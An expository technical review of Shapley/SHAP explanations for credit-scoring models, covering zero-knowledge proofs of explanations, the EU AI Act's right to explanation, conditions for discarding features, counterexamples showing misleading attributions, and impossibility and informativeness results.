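Without the shared random number, a lender could run the software repeatedly and report the result it liked best. ExpProof also saves time by having the lender supply a solution to a related problem, called the dual, instead of repeating the fitting procedure inside the proof. The dual solution bounds how far the fit can be from the best one.

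On a server with 64 processors, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most about 13 KB in size. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 refused applicants would take 25 hours to generate. These figures are for small networks with two layers of 16 units and explanations that used 300 sampled points. Converting the weights to the number format that the proof system requires lowered test accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

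When an applicant is far from the decision boundary, all the sampled points may get the same decision, so LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. A variant called BorderLIME first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision. Its proofs took 4.9 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes for the corresponding version of standard LIME.

No published system of this kind appears to exist for the SHAP values of features. The closest is *ZK-Value* (2026), which proves Shapley values for training records instead of features. It relies on those values having a closed form, which a general neural network's SHAP values don't have. Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, prove explanations of image classifiers, but they use activation maps, which highlight parts of an image. They avoided methods that remove features partly because doing so can produce unrealistic inputs.

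Much of ExpProof could probably carry over to KernelSHAP, which follows similar steps. The main obstacle is the number of model evaluations the proof has to cover. With up to eight features, exact baseline values take at most 256 evaluations, fewer than the 300 in ExpProof's tests. With 20 features, the Hoeffding bound for an error of one point requires 1.8 million evaluations.

Such a proof would certify the computation but not the choice of model. Yadav and co-authors acknowledge that a lender can train a model to make biased predictions while producing harmless explanations, then commit to that model and pass every check. They suggest that the lender also prove how it trained the model, and other researchers have studied proofs of this kind. Someone would still have to judge whether the training data and procedure were acceptable.

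The lender could also choose the background data to get the ranking it wants. Suppose it commits to the original credit model f and to a background sample in which everyone has high debt and 87.5 percent have high income. The average score is still 35, but the applicant's exact marginal values are now 6.25 for income and 38.75 for debt. The lender could supply a valid proof for these values, and they would pass the efficiency check, as would explanations based on the original data. To prevent this, an auditor could require the lender to commit to its full customer records, check those records, and use a shared random number to draw the background rows.

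### What Article 86 asks for

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but does not require a proof. Article 86, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person has the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that uses the system. These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

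Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). SHAP values might help a lender describe the main elements of a refusal, but they do not describe the system's role, such as whether a low score leads to automatic refusal or only to a review by a loan officer. Article 86 does not specify an explanation method, an error limit or a way to verify the result. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The swapped values would fail that standard because they would lead the applicant to dispute the wrong factor.

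Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86.

The right may not yet help many people who are refused a loan. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The Digital Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86, so a lender that keeps its current model might never owe an explanation under it. The applicant would still have the separate right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

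## Deciding whether a feature with a small value can be ignored

A small aggregate SHAP value (the mean absolute SHAP value over the data) can lead someone to drop a feature that matters, even when the explanation has been verified. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) note in *MinShap* that methods that select features by aggregate SHAP value typically use a cut-off chosen by the user and generally offer no statistical guarantee. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected examples from the sciences, including a wastewater study that picked 4 of 32 features for a closer look and an ageing study that picked 20 of 48. They found that scientists are careful about deleting the other features. A lender that wants a cheaper model may be less careful.

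### A value of zero for a feature the model uses

In the main counterexample of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The model's output on the ring varies with both coordinates, but the marginal SHAP value of the first coordinate is exactly 0 at every point of the ring.

They found this model with a linear program. They divided the plane into grid cells and gave the model one output per cell. SHAP values are linear in these outputs, so the constraints could set the first coordinate's SHAP value to 0 in every cell on the ring. Under these constraints, the program maximized the difference between the outputs of two cells with the same second coordinate.

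For example, suppose a lender has four equally common types of applicant, and its model gives the scores in the three-by-three table. Scores in parentheses are for combinations that no applicant has.

| Income | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (70) | 30 | (70) |
| Medium | 40 | (40) | 40 |
| High | (10) | 50 | (10) |

The average score is 40, and an applicant with high income and medium debt scores 50. If income is added first, the marginal value function combines high income with debts from the data, half of which are medium. These scores average 30, so income contributes −10. If income is added second, it raises the score from 40 to 50 and contributes +10. Income's SHAP value is the average of the two contributions, which is 0.

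The same cancellation happens for low income, and medium income contributes nothing in either order. Income's aggregate SHAP value is therefore 0, while debt's is 5. But income alone determines every real applicant's score, so the lender could drop debt but not income, even though income has the smaller value.

### Checking the combinations that nobody has

A feature can be discarded over a set of inputs if changing only that feature, while staying within the set, never changes the output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that SHAP values can establish this if they are also computed for combinations of feature values outside the data.

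In the extended distribution, each feature is drawn independently from its marginal distribution, which is its distribution in the data when the other features are ignored. The extended support is the set of inputs this can produce, which in the example is all nine cells. The theorem states that a feature can be discarded over the extended support if and only if its marginal SHAP value is 0 for every input in that support.

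Income fails this test. For high income and low debt, it contributes −10 when it is added first and −30 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is −20.

Real applicants belong to the extended support, so a feature that passes the test can also be discarded for them. Debt can be discarded for real applicants, but it fails the test because its SHAP value for high income and low debt is −10. A lender relying on the test may therefore keep a feature it doesn't need.

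### Why the theorem holds

One direction is the null player axiom, since a feature that never affects the output gets 0. The other direction has a short proof for two features. If feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 everywhere on the extended support, its two contributions cancel at every point:

f(x) = v(2) + v(none) − v(1)

Here v(1) depends only on feature 1, v(2) depends only on feature 2, and v(none) is constant. If we fix feature 1 and average both sides over feature 2, the left side becomes v(1) and the right side becomes a constant minus v(1). So v(1) is half that constant and doesn't depend on feature 1, which means f doesn't either. This argument fails in the credit example because the equation holds only for real applicants, while the averaging also includes combinations of feature values that no applicant has.

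Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat each coalition as an operator, a rule that turns the model f into another function of the input. The SHAP value of feature i is Af − Bf, where A is the weighted average of the operators for coalitions that include i, and B is the weighted average for coalitions that don't. Bf never depends on feature i. If the SHAP value is 0 everywhere, Af equals Bf, so Af doesn't depend on feature i either.

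It remains to show that A cannot hide a dependence that f has. A turns functions that ignore feature i into functions that ignore feature i, so it is enough to show that A is invertible. (This is immediate when there are finitely many possible inputs, and they reduce the general case to a finite one.)

The full coalition's operator leaves f unchanged and has a weight of 1/n in A. Applying any coalition's operator twice has the same effect as applying it once, so its eigenvalues are all 0 or 1. If the operators commuted, every eigenvalue of A would be at least 1/n, and A would be invertible. They don't always commute when features are dependent, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie theory to show that all the operators can be written as upper triangular matrices in the same coordinates. The eigenvalues are then on the diagonals, and the same bound follows.

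### Small values instead of zero

Values computed from real data are rarely exactly 0, so the approximate theorem deals with small values. It applies to any model f with outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's aggregate SHAP value is at most ε, some function g that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from f of less than n²ε, where both the SHAP values and the difference are computed over the extended distribution. The closest such g averages f over the values in the feature's column, with the other features held fixed.

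This bound is weak for a model with 20 features. A function that always returns 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any model with outputs between 0 and 1. The theorem improves on this only if ε is below 0.000625, which is 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 80. To guarantee a typical (root mean square) difference of at most one point, the aggregate value would have to be at most about 0.00003 points.

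The proof also shows that the root mean square difference is at most n times the root mean square SHAP value, which is a more useful bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then replace the squares with absolute values, which are larger than the squares for numbers below 1. A lender that keeps the squares can guarantee a root mean square difference of at most one point with a root mean square SHAP value of 0.05 points, which is over a thousand times larger than the aggregate value required above.

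The bound includes the factor n because SHAP splits an interaction among all n features equally between them, so each feature's value includes only one nth of it. If no interaction involves more than k features, k can replace n. In the three-by-three example, income's root mean square SHAP value is 10 points, so the bound is 20 points. The true difference is 15.8 points, and the bound from the aggregate value is 40 points.

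These differences may be larger on real data. In the example, each real type of applicant makes up a quarter of the data but only an eighth of the extended distribution, so the mean squared difference could at most double. With ten identical yes-or-no columns, each split evenly, it could be up to 512 times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strongly correlated features, which a lender may be particularly likely to want to drop.

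### The procedure with KernelSHAP

To apply this to KernelSHAP, only the data need to change:

1. Shuffle each column of the data matrix separately. This keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features.
2. Run KernelSHAP on every row of the shuffled matrix, with the same matrix as background data.
3. Average the absolute values for the feature in question.

If this average is at most ε, the theorem gives a mean squared difference below n²(ε + η), where η is the largest gap, over all features, between an aggregate KernelSHAP value and its limit as the sample grows. The theorem does not require the KernelSHAP values for individual rows to be accurate, and its proof uses KernelSHAP's formula directly.

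This independence from accuracy is limited. KernelSHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes all coalitions, so the limit is the true aggregate value and η measures the error in estimating it. However, large errors on individual rows don't matter if the average absolute value is still accurate. Random errors also tend to increase this average, which makes a feature look more important and so less likely to be dropped. Certifying that a feature can be ignored is difficult because η is unknown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite evidence that it is usually small but give no formula for it.

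They also say that there are better ways to eliminate features, and that their theorems are meant for people who already use SHAP this way. A lender that can run its model could, for example, take a shuffled row, replace only that feature with another value from its column, and compare the two scores. Half the mean squared change equals the mean squared difference between f and the closest g. If scores range from 0 to 80 and none of 1,000 random replacements changes the score, the root mean square difference between f and that g is at most 3.1 points with 95 percent confidence, by the same reasoning as for two models that agree on 1,000 applicants. The test takes 2,000 model calls and doesn't require SHAP values.

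### What the certificate leaves open

The theorems concern one model and one feature at a time. But if several features each have values of exactly 0 over the extended support, the lender can drop all of them together. This works because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove, one can change the features one after another without leaving the extended support. The reasoning fails on the real data alone. For example, if income and postcode are copies of each other, the lender can drop either one but not both.

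If the values are small but not 0, the errors from dropping features accumulate. On the extended distribution, the mean squared difference from dropping several features is at most the sum of their individual mean squared differences, so dropping 16 features that each make a root-mean-square difference of one point could make a difference of up to four points.

The certificate doesn't apply to a retrained model, which may rely on features that the old one ignored. It also doesn't show whether a feature would be useful for a new model. Zheng and Raskutti distinguish a feature's contribution from its redundancy. A feature is redundant if it adds nothing once all the others are known. In their example, one feature influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. These could be education, income and savings, with repayment as the outcome.

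In this example, each set of features is scored by how well it predicts the outcome. The three Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Education and income have positive values even though both are redundant once savings are known, so a lender could retrain without them and predict the outcome equally well.

MinShap replaces the Shapley average with a feature's smallest contribution, which is 0 for both redundant features. This works only if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. If the outcome depends on whether two coin flips match, each flip adds nothing alone, but together they determine the outcome. Each flip's smallest contribution is therefore 0, although neither flip is redundant. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assumption.

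The same chain shows why the certificate doesn't prove that a feature has no causal effect on the outcome. If the lender's model uses only savings, education's SHAP value is 0 over the whole extended support, and the lender can safely remove education from the model's inputs. More education could still make people more likely to repay, because it raises their income and savings.

### Small values for a single applicant

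An applicant who has only one prediction cannot use averages over the data. In a single explanation, a feature's SHAP value may be small because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

Logic-based explanations give a strict test for whether a feature matters to a particular decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the decision. It is never needed to change the decision either, because any set of changes that reverses the decision still reverses it without that feature.

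*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example where a relevant feature has a value of 0. In lending terms, suppose a model approves existing customers if their account history is good and new customers if their credit report is good. All combinations of customer type, account history and credit report are equally likely. The model approves an existing customer with a good history and a good report.

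A feature with a Shapley value of 0 can still be relevant. For example, being an existing customer raises the chance of approval by 0.25 when only the account history is known, and lowers it by 0.25 when only the credit report is known. The two effects cancel, and it changes nothing in all other cases, so its Shapley value is 0. But being an existing customer with a good account history guarantees approval, while a good history alone does not. An explanation that left out customer status would not show why the account history mattered.

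### An irrelevant feature with the largest value

The opposite error is also possible. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, construct a model with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. Suppose a lender uses this rule to flag for review any online application that passes exactly two of three checks. One online application passes all three, so it isn't flagged.

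The only abductive explanation consists of the three checks, so the online feature is irrelevant. If all three pass, the lender doesn't flag the application, whether it arrives online or at a branch. If any check is unknown, it might have failed, and the lender might then flag the application.

To calculate its Shapley value, we again assume that all combinations are equally likely. The table shows the chance of a flag before and after we learn that the application is online.

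| Checks already known | Before | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is equally likely in a random order of the four features, so the online feature gets a value of 0.17. The four values must add up to 0 − 0.1875 = −0.1875, so each of the three checks gets −0.12. The online feature therefore has the largest absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

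The baseline value function doesn't solve the problem. With a branch application that fails all three checks as the baseline, the online feature gets a Shapley value of 0.25 and each check gets −0.083.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for any number of features from four up. In their construction, the problem gets worse as the number of features grows. With ten checks and a flag for passing exactly nine, the online feature gets 0.090 and each check gets −0.0095. *A Refutation* doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. Of all yes-or-no functions of four features, only about 1.9 percent have an input where an irrelevant feature has the largest value, but more than 99 percent have an input where an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with a Lipschitz bound,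 so requiring a smooth model may not help.

### Relevance and contribution

One reply is that relevance and contribution are different properties. Relevance concerns what guarantees this decision, while a Shapley value averages over cases where some of the other features are still unknown. In those cases, learning that an application is online doubles the chance of a flag. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a related objection, that some attribution methods are meant to rank features, not to select the relevant ones.

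They respond that researchers have presented Shapley values as giving 0 to any feature with no influence on the prediction. This is a fair criticism of that description but not of the null player axiom, which doesn't apply here because the online feature adds something to most coalitions. The counterexamples therefore don't refute Shapley's theorem, but they do show that a decision doesn't always depend on a feature with a large value, and that an explanation can't always omit a feature with a small one.

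Relevance also doesn't measure how much a feature matters, which a lender may want to know. It treats every combination of feature values as possible, including those that no applicant has.

### A value function based on sufficiency

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. It sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the decision and to 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value is then 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise attributes the earlier failures entirely to the value function.

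In the flagging example, v(S) is 1 only if S contains all three checks. This is a unanimity game, so each check gets 1/3 and the online feature gets 0. In the approval example, the existing-customer feature gets 1/6.

The new values can be much harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a family of logical circuits for which the usual SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva had expected this, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is already NP-complete for such circuits.

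A version that needs less computation runs the ordinary SHAP software on a model that outputs 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes. Létoffé and colleagues tested this on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. They counted 43 cases where ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and found none with the modified version. These trees had more than two possible outputs. For a yes-or-no model, the modification can at most reverse the signs of the values, so the online feature would still have the largest absolute value.

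If the model returns a score, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as a different result (the tolerance). In the credit model 40I + 20D + 20ID, the applicant with high income and low debt scores 80. The table shows the new values for this applicant at different tolerances, with every combination of features allowed.

| Largest change that counts as the same result | Income | Debt | Postcode |
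|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 40 points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 points | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 40 points, high income alone is sufficient, so debt is irrelevant. With 60 points, low debt alone is also sufficient, so debt becomes relevant again. A certificate that a feature is irrelevant to a score must therefore include the tolerance. The new values also add up to 1 instead of 45 points, so they no longer show how much of the score each feature accounts for.

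## Deciding whether the values reveal how the model behaves

An applicant who learns that income added points to their score may conclude that a higher income would raise it further. Exact Shapley values don't support this inference, even for a model with a single feature.

Suppose the feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant has x = 0.75. Compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 0.75 − (x − 0.75) − (24/7)(x − 0.75)²

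Models f and g both give this applicant 0.75, and both average 0.5 over the population. Since there is only one feature, the efficiency axiom assigns the whole difference to x, so its SHAP value is 0.25 under either model. But at x = 0.75, the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −1. If the applicant raises x to 0.85, f returns 0.85 and g returns about 0.62. Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP values doesn't distinguish the models, because the two versions are identical with one feature.

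### Why no test can be sure to beat guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats inferring a model's behavior from feature attributions as hypothesis testing. The user asks how the model behaves when one feature moves by at most δ and the others stay fixed. If the user wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output is constant in that feature, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. For an applicant who wants a better score, the hypotheses are that the output rises and that it falls. A test takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

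A test's specificity is its probability of not rejecting a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is its probability of rejecting a false one. Both are worst-case probabilities over the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. A test that flips a biased coin and rejects 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and the two add up to 1 whatever the coin's bias.

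The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up one curve per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. Marginal SHAP values and integrated gradients have both properties. The class of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. Under these conditions, the specificity of any test is at most 1 minus its sensitivity, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

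The opening example shows the idea of the proof. With δ = 0.1 and f(x) = x, we can replace the rising line between 0.65 and 0.85 with its mirror image, 1.5 − x, and join the ends to the rest of the line with two short, steep segments. The new model falls around the applicant, but its prediction for the applicant is still 0.75. Its average is still 0.5 because the increase in its values to the left of 0.75 cancels the decrease to the right. A flat segment at height 0.75 also preserves both numbers, so the rising, falling and flat models all have a SHAP value of 0.25.

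A test that uses only this value must reject with the same probability q for all three models, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q.

The explanation can also change while the model stays the same around the applicant. Raising f by 0.5 everywhere outside the neighbourhood lowers the SHAP value from 0.25 to about −0.15.

Another complete and linear method would not help, because completeness alone requires the attribution in a one-feature model to equal the prediction minus the average. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, each with its own curve. The argument also does not depend on steep segments, since the slope of g stays between about −4.1 and 4.1.

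### Tests on trained networks

The theorem establishes that a misleading model exists for every test, but not how common such models are. To investigate this, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data. They computed SHAP values and integrated gradients for various features and compared them with how the networks behaved. The two tasks were to tell whether the output rose or fell with a feature, for instance on a wine quality dataset, and whether it varied with the feature at all, for instance on the image dataset CIFAR-10.

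The pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line for random guessing. Accuracy can look better than this because, if the output rises in 70 percent of cases, always answering "rises" is right 70 percent of the time without using an explanation. The attributions did no better than such guessing. These results suggest that the theorem matters beyond contrived functions. However, they are reported as curves without a summary score, and a lender cannot convert those curves into an error rate for its own model.

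*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports similar problems inside a language model. Its features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate components. The study compared SHAP rankings of these components with the measured effects of intervening on them, and most of the associations disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. SHAP values for individual inputs did predict the direction of an effect better than global averages did. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one task, so it gives little idea of what is typical.

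Someone who knows what typical models look like can often guess correctly how a particular model behaves. If a lender's scores nearly always rise with income, "more income would help" will usually be true whatever the SHAP value is. A lender can also guarantee that more income never lowers any applicant's score by training its model under that constraint.

### Asking the model directly

Running the model on a changed input answers a specific question. One evaluation at x = 0.85 separates f from g.

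Testing a claim about a whole range requires more evaluations and a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test of whether the output is constant in the applicant's neighbourhood. The test evaluates the model at random points there and rejects the hypothesis of a constant output if any result differs from the applicant's. It never rejects a constant model, so its specificity is 1. If the model has a known Lipschitz constant, the test's sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of evaluations grows.

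For example, suppose a feature can change a credit score by at most 60 points per unit, and the lender wants to know whether moving it by up to 0.1 in either direction matters. If the score differs from the applicant's by a full point somewhere in that range, it must differ at least slightly over a stretch 1/60 of a unit long, a twelfth of the range. If the lender evaluates the score at 35 random points in the range, the chance of finding a difference is then at least 95 percent.

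The lender can do better by testing evenly spaced points, three on each side of the applicant and 1/30 of a unit apart. If all six scores equal the applicant's, the score is certain to stay within one point of the applicant's throughout the range, because no point in it is more than 1/60 of a unit from a tested one. By comparison, permutation sampling needed about 1.8 million model calls to certify 20 Shapley values to within one point.

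The six evaluations cover one feature of one applicant, with everything else fixed. If several features may change together, each additional feature multiplies the number of evaluations. The lender also needs a valid limit on the slope, which can be hard to get for a neural network. For a tree model, the lender can instead test one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds for the feature, which gives an exact answer. The applicant usually cannot run any of these checks without the lender's help.

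### When an explanation narrows down the model

A Shapley value might still carry some information about the model, even if it doesn't reveal a slope. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* defines an informative explanation in a way that doesn't depend on what the user wants to know. The definition compares two sets of models, both drawn from a class that the user considers possible. The first set contains the models that make the observed prediction, and the second contains the models in the first set that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than the first.

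Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. Each of n inputs drawn from the data gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss. A model's score is the average, over these inputs, of its output times the label. The complexity is the highest score in the set, averaged over all possible draws of inputs and labels.

Suppose a model has one yes-or-no feature, whose two values are equally common, and outputs between −1 and 1. The applicant has the value 1 and an output of 0.5, while the output for 0 could be anything in that range. With n = 1, the drawn input is 0 half the time, and some possible model matches the label and scores 1. Otherwise the input is 1, every possible model returns 0.5, and the products of label and output average 0. The complexity is therefore 0.5. Now suppose the applicant also learns that the SHAP value is 0.25. This fixes the output for 0 at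 0, leaving only one possible model. The complexity drops to 0, so the explanation is informative.

When decision trees can have unlimited depth, the marginal SHAP explanation is uninformative for every tree, every input and every n. The proposition assumes that the data distribution has a density, so that no exact feature value has a positive probability, and that outputs lie between −1 and 1.

The example with a single feature between 0 and 1 shows why. If 1,000 applicants are drawn with random labels, a deep tree can match every label by putting each applicant in a separate leaf a billionth of a unit wide. Together, these leaves change the average output by at most two millionths, which the tree can offset elsewhere. With more features, the SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the person being explained. Randomly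 drawn applicants share no exact values with that person, so the small leaves can avoid those inputs.

SHAP passes the test for shallow trees. If the density is positive everywhere and the depth is at most K, then for every tree and every input there is a sample size N such that the explanation is informative for all n ≥ N. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. The proof chooses sample points and labels that a tree can fit only by using all its leaves, so its average output can vary little. By efficiency, the SHAP values sum to the prediction minus this average, so the values and the prediction together determine it. The points can be chosen so that no tree both fits the labels and has that average.

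This positive result is weaker than it sounds. The proof uses only the sum of the SHAP values, so a lender that published its average score and no attributions would pass the same test. The proof can also require an enormous sample. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 300, and at depth 300 the proof would use at least 2³⁰⁰ points, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* describes informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

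The negative result depends just as much on the class of models considered possible. An auditor who knows that a lender uses trees of depth 3 can rule out trees of other depths, but an applicant who knows nothing about the model can't.

### Adding a guarantee

The paper concludes that local explanations in their current form are uninformative unless the developer either vouches that the model is simple or certifies that the explanation is stable around the input. Without one of these additions, according to the paper, such explanations are probably unsuitable for audits or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act.

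A proven property of the model can make a SHAP value more informative. Suppose the lender in the opening example proves that the output never changes by more than 1 per unit of x. If such a model's output doesn't rise anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85, its SHAP value at 0.75 is at most 0.2425, because its outputs elsewhere can't fall far enough below the prediction to give a larger value. A value of 0.25 therefore proves that the output rises somewhere in that range. If the proven limit is 4.2 instead of 1, g is possible again, so a value of 0.25 no longer proves this. If a certificate included the SHAP value but only the word "smooth" instead of the limit, readers couldn't distinguish the two cases.

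Reporting the slope can be more useful if the lender also limits how fast the slope changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that gradients are informative for models with limits on both the slope and its rate of change, while a limit on the slope alone is not enough. The slope of g at 0.75 is −1 and changes by 48/7 per unit. These two numbers are enough to prove that raising x by 0.1 lowers the output by between 0.066 and 0.134.

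The alternative is Günther and colleagues' locally stable explanation, which certifies the SHAP values over a region of positive probability. It is informative even among all trees or all continuous models with outputs between 0 and 1, if the tolerances sum to less than the prediction or less than 1 minus the prediction.

A certificate can easily qualify as "informative". For a prediction of 0.5, tolerances that add up to 0.49 are small enough, although they allow any output from 0.01 to 0.99 within the region. If they add up to 0.02, the output must stay between 0.48 and 0.52, a range narrow enough to be useful. Both cases count as informative, so the certificate should include the region and the tolerances.

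### Additive models and comparisons between people

SHAP works best on additive models. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg proved in 2023 that, for these models, the marginal Shapley values recover each feature's curve minus the curve's average value.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. With one feature each, f and g are both additive, and the SHAP value correctly gives the height of each curve at 0.75, which happens to be the same for both. One point on a curve doesn't determine its slope, which is why *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* can prove that a single SHAP explanation is uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth.

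Two explanations are more useful than one. In the additive model 40I + 20D, with both features evenly split, income has a Shapley value of +20 for people with high income and −20 for people with low income. The difference of 40 is exactly how much anyone's score changes when their income switches between low and high, whatever their debt. So if the lender can prove from the model's structure that it is additive, comparing two explanations gives a certified answer for those two feature values, but not for values in between.

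Such comparisons go wrong when features interact. In the credit model 40I + 20D + 20ID, the marginal value of income for applicants with low debt is 27.5 if their income is high and −27.5 if it is low, a difference of 55. But their scores differ by 60. The other 5 points appear in the value of debt, which is 17.5 if income is high and 12.5 if it is low, even though debt is low in both cases.

For any model with two features, changing a feature shifts its marginal SHAP value by the average of two effects: the change in this person's score (60 here) and the mean effect of the same change over the data (50). These effects can have opposite signs. If a change raises scores by 30 points on average but lowers this applicant's score by 10, the feature's SHAP value rises by 10 even though the applicant's score falls.

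Günther and colleagues found such a reversal in a heart-disease model made of 100 boosted trees of depth 3. Among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, the SHAP value of age tended to rise with age. A doctor would probably infer that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older, but when the researchers raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell.

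Their "explanation card" therefore adds a trend line and an envelope to the neighbours' SHAP values. To draw the envelope, the software varies the age of each person in the comparison, keeps their other features fixed, and records the largest and smallest change in the prediction. The doctor can treat the trend line as a reasonable guide to what the model does with age if the envelope is narrow, but not if it is wide. The information about what would happen at another age comes from these extra model runs, so the method works partly by testing the model directly.

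They also prove that a model is nearly additive within a region if each feature's SHAP value varies little once the feature's own value is known. If this remaining variance is at most ε for each of n features, some additive model has a mean squared difference from the original of at most n²ε over the region. With 20 features and a remaining standard deviation of at most 0.05 points in each SHAP value, the root mean square difference is at most one point. This is an average, so the error for a particular person could be larger.

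### Credit without prediction

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* argues that the common explanation algorithms all probe the model at other inputs, so their results inevitably depend on its behaviour there. This responds to the objection that SHAP was never meant to predict anything. On that view, the values divide one score among the features, and an exact division remains true whatever the model does at other inputs.

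That answer is only partly convincing. It shows that a SHAP value depends on what the model does elsewhere, but the recipient may not want to infer the model's behavior from the value. A lender may only want to record how a score came to be 45 points above average under a stated rule, and none of the theorems prevents it from certifying this. But such a record is easy to misread. In the opening example, "x contributed +0.25" means the same as "the applicant scored 0.25 above average", but only the first sounds like advice.

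Shapley values also depend on parts of the model that don't apply to the applicant. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that switches between two linear formulas, with independent features. In lending terms, suppose half of all customers are new and half have a good credit report, which adds 40 points to a new customer's score and nothing to an existing customer's. An existing customer's good report is still credited with 5 points, because it adds 10 points on average in the half of the feature orderings where it comes before the customer's status, and nothing in the other half. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general formula for piecewise linear models on box-shaped regions and argue that the same difficulty affects ReLU networks.

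Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse a model predicts the outcome for each record when trained without a given feature. It groups records with similar losses and gives each person the average for their group. This has better statistical foundations, but it measures how useful a feature is for predicting repayment instead of how the lender's model would respond to a change. If income and postcode are copies of each other, leaving out either one doesn't make predictions worse, so both would get 0.

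Shapley values can also help choose which changes to try. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) starts from changes that another method has found to produce the desired result, and uses a variant of Shapley values to select which ones to keep. Across four datasets and twelve models, the method achieved the same results with 26 to 45 percent of the original feature changes. A lender could test the shortened list on its model before giving it to an applicant, so the advice would not depend on the Shapley values reliably describing the model's behaviour.
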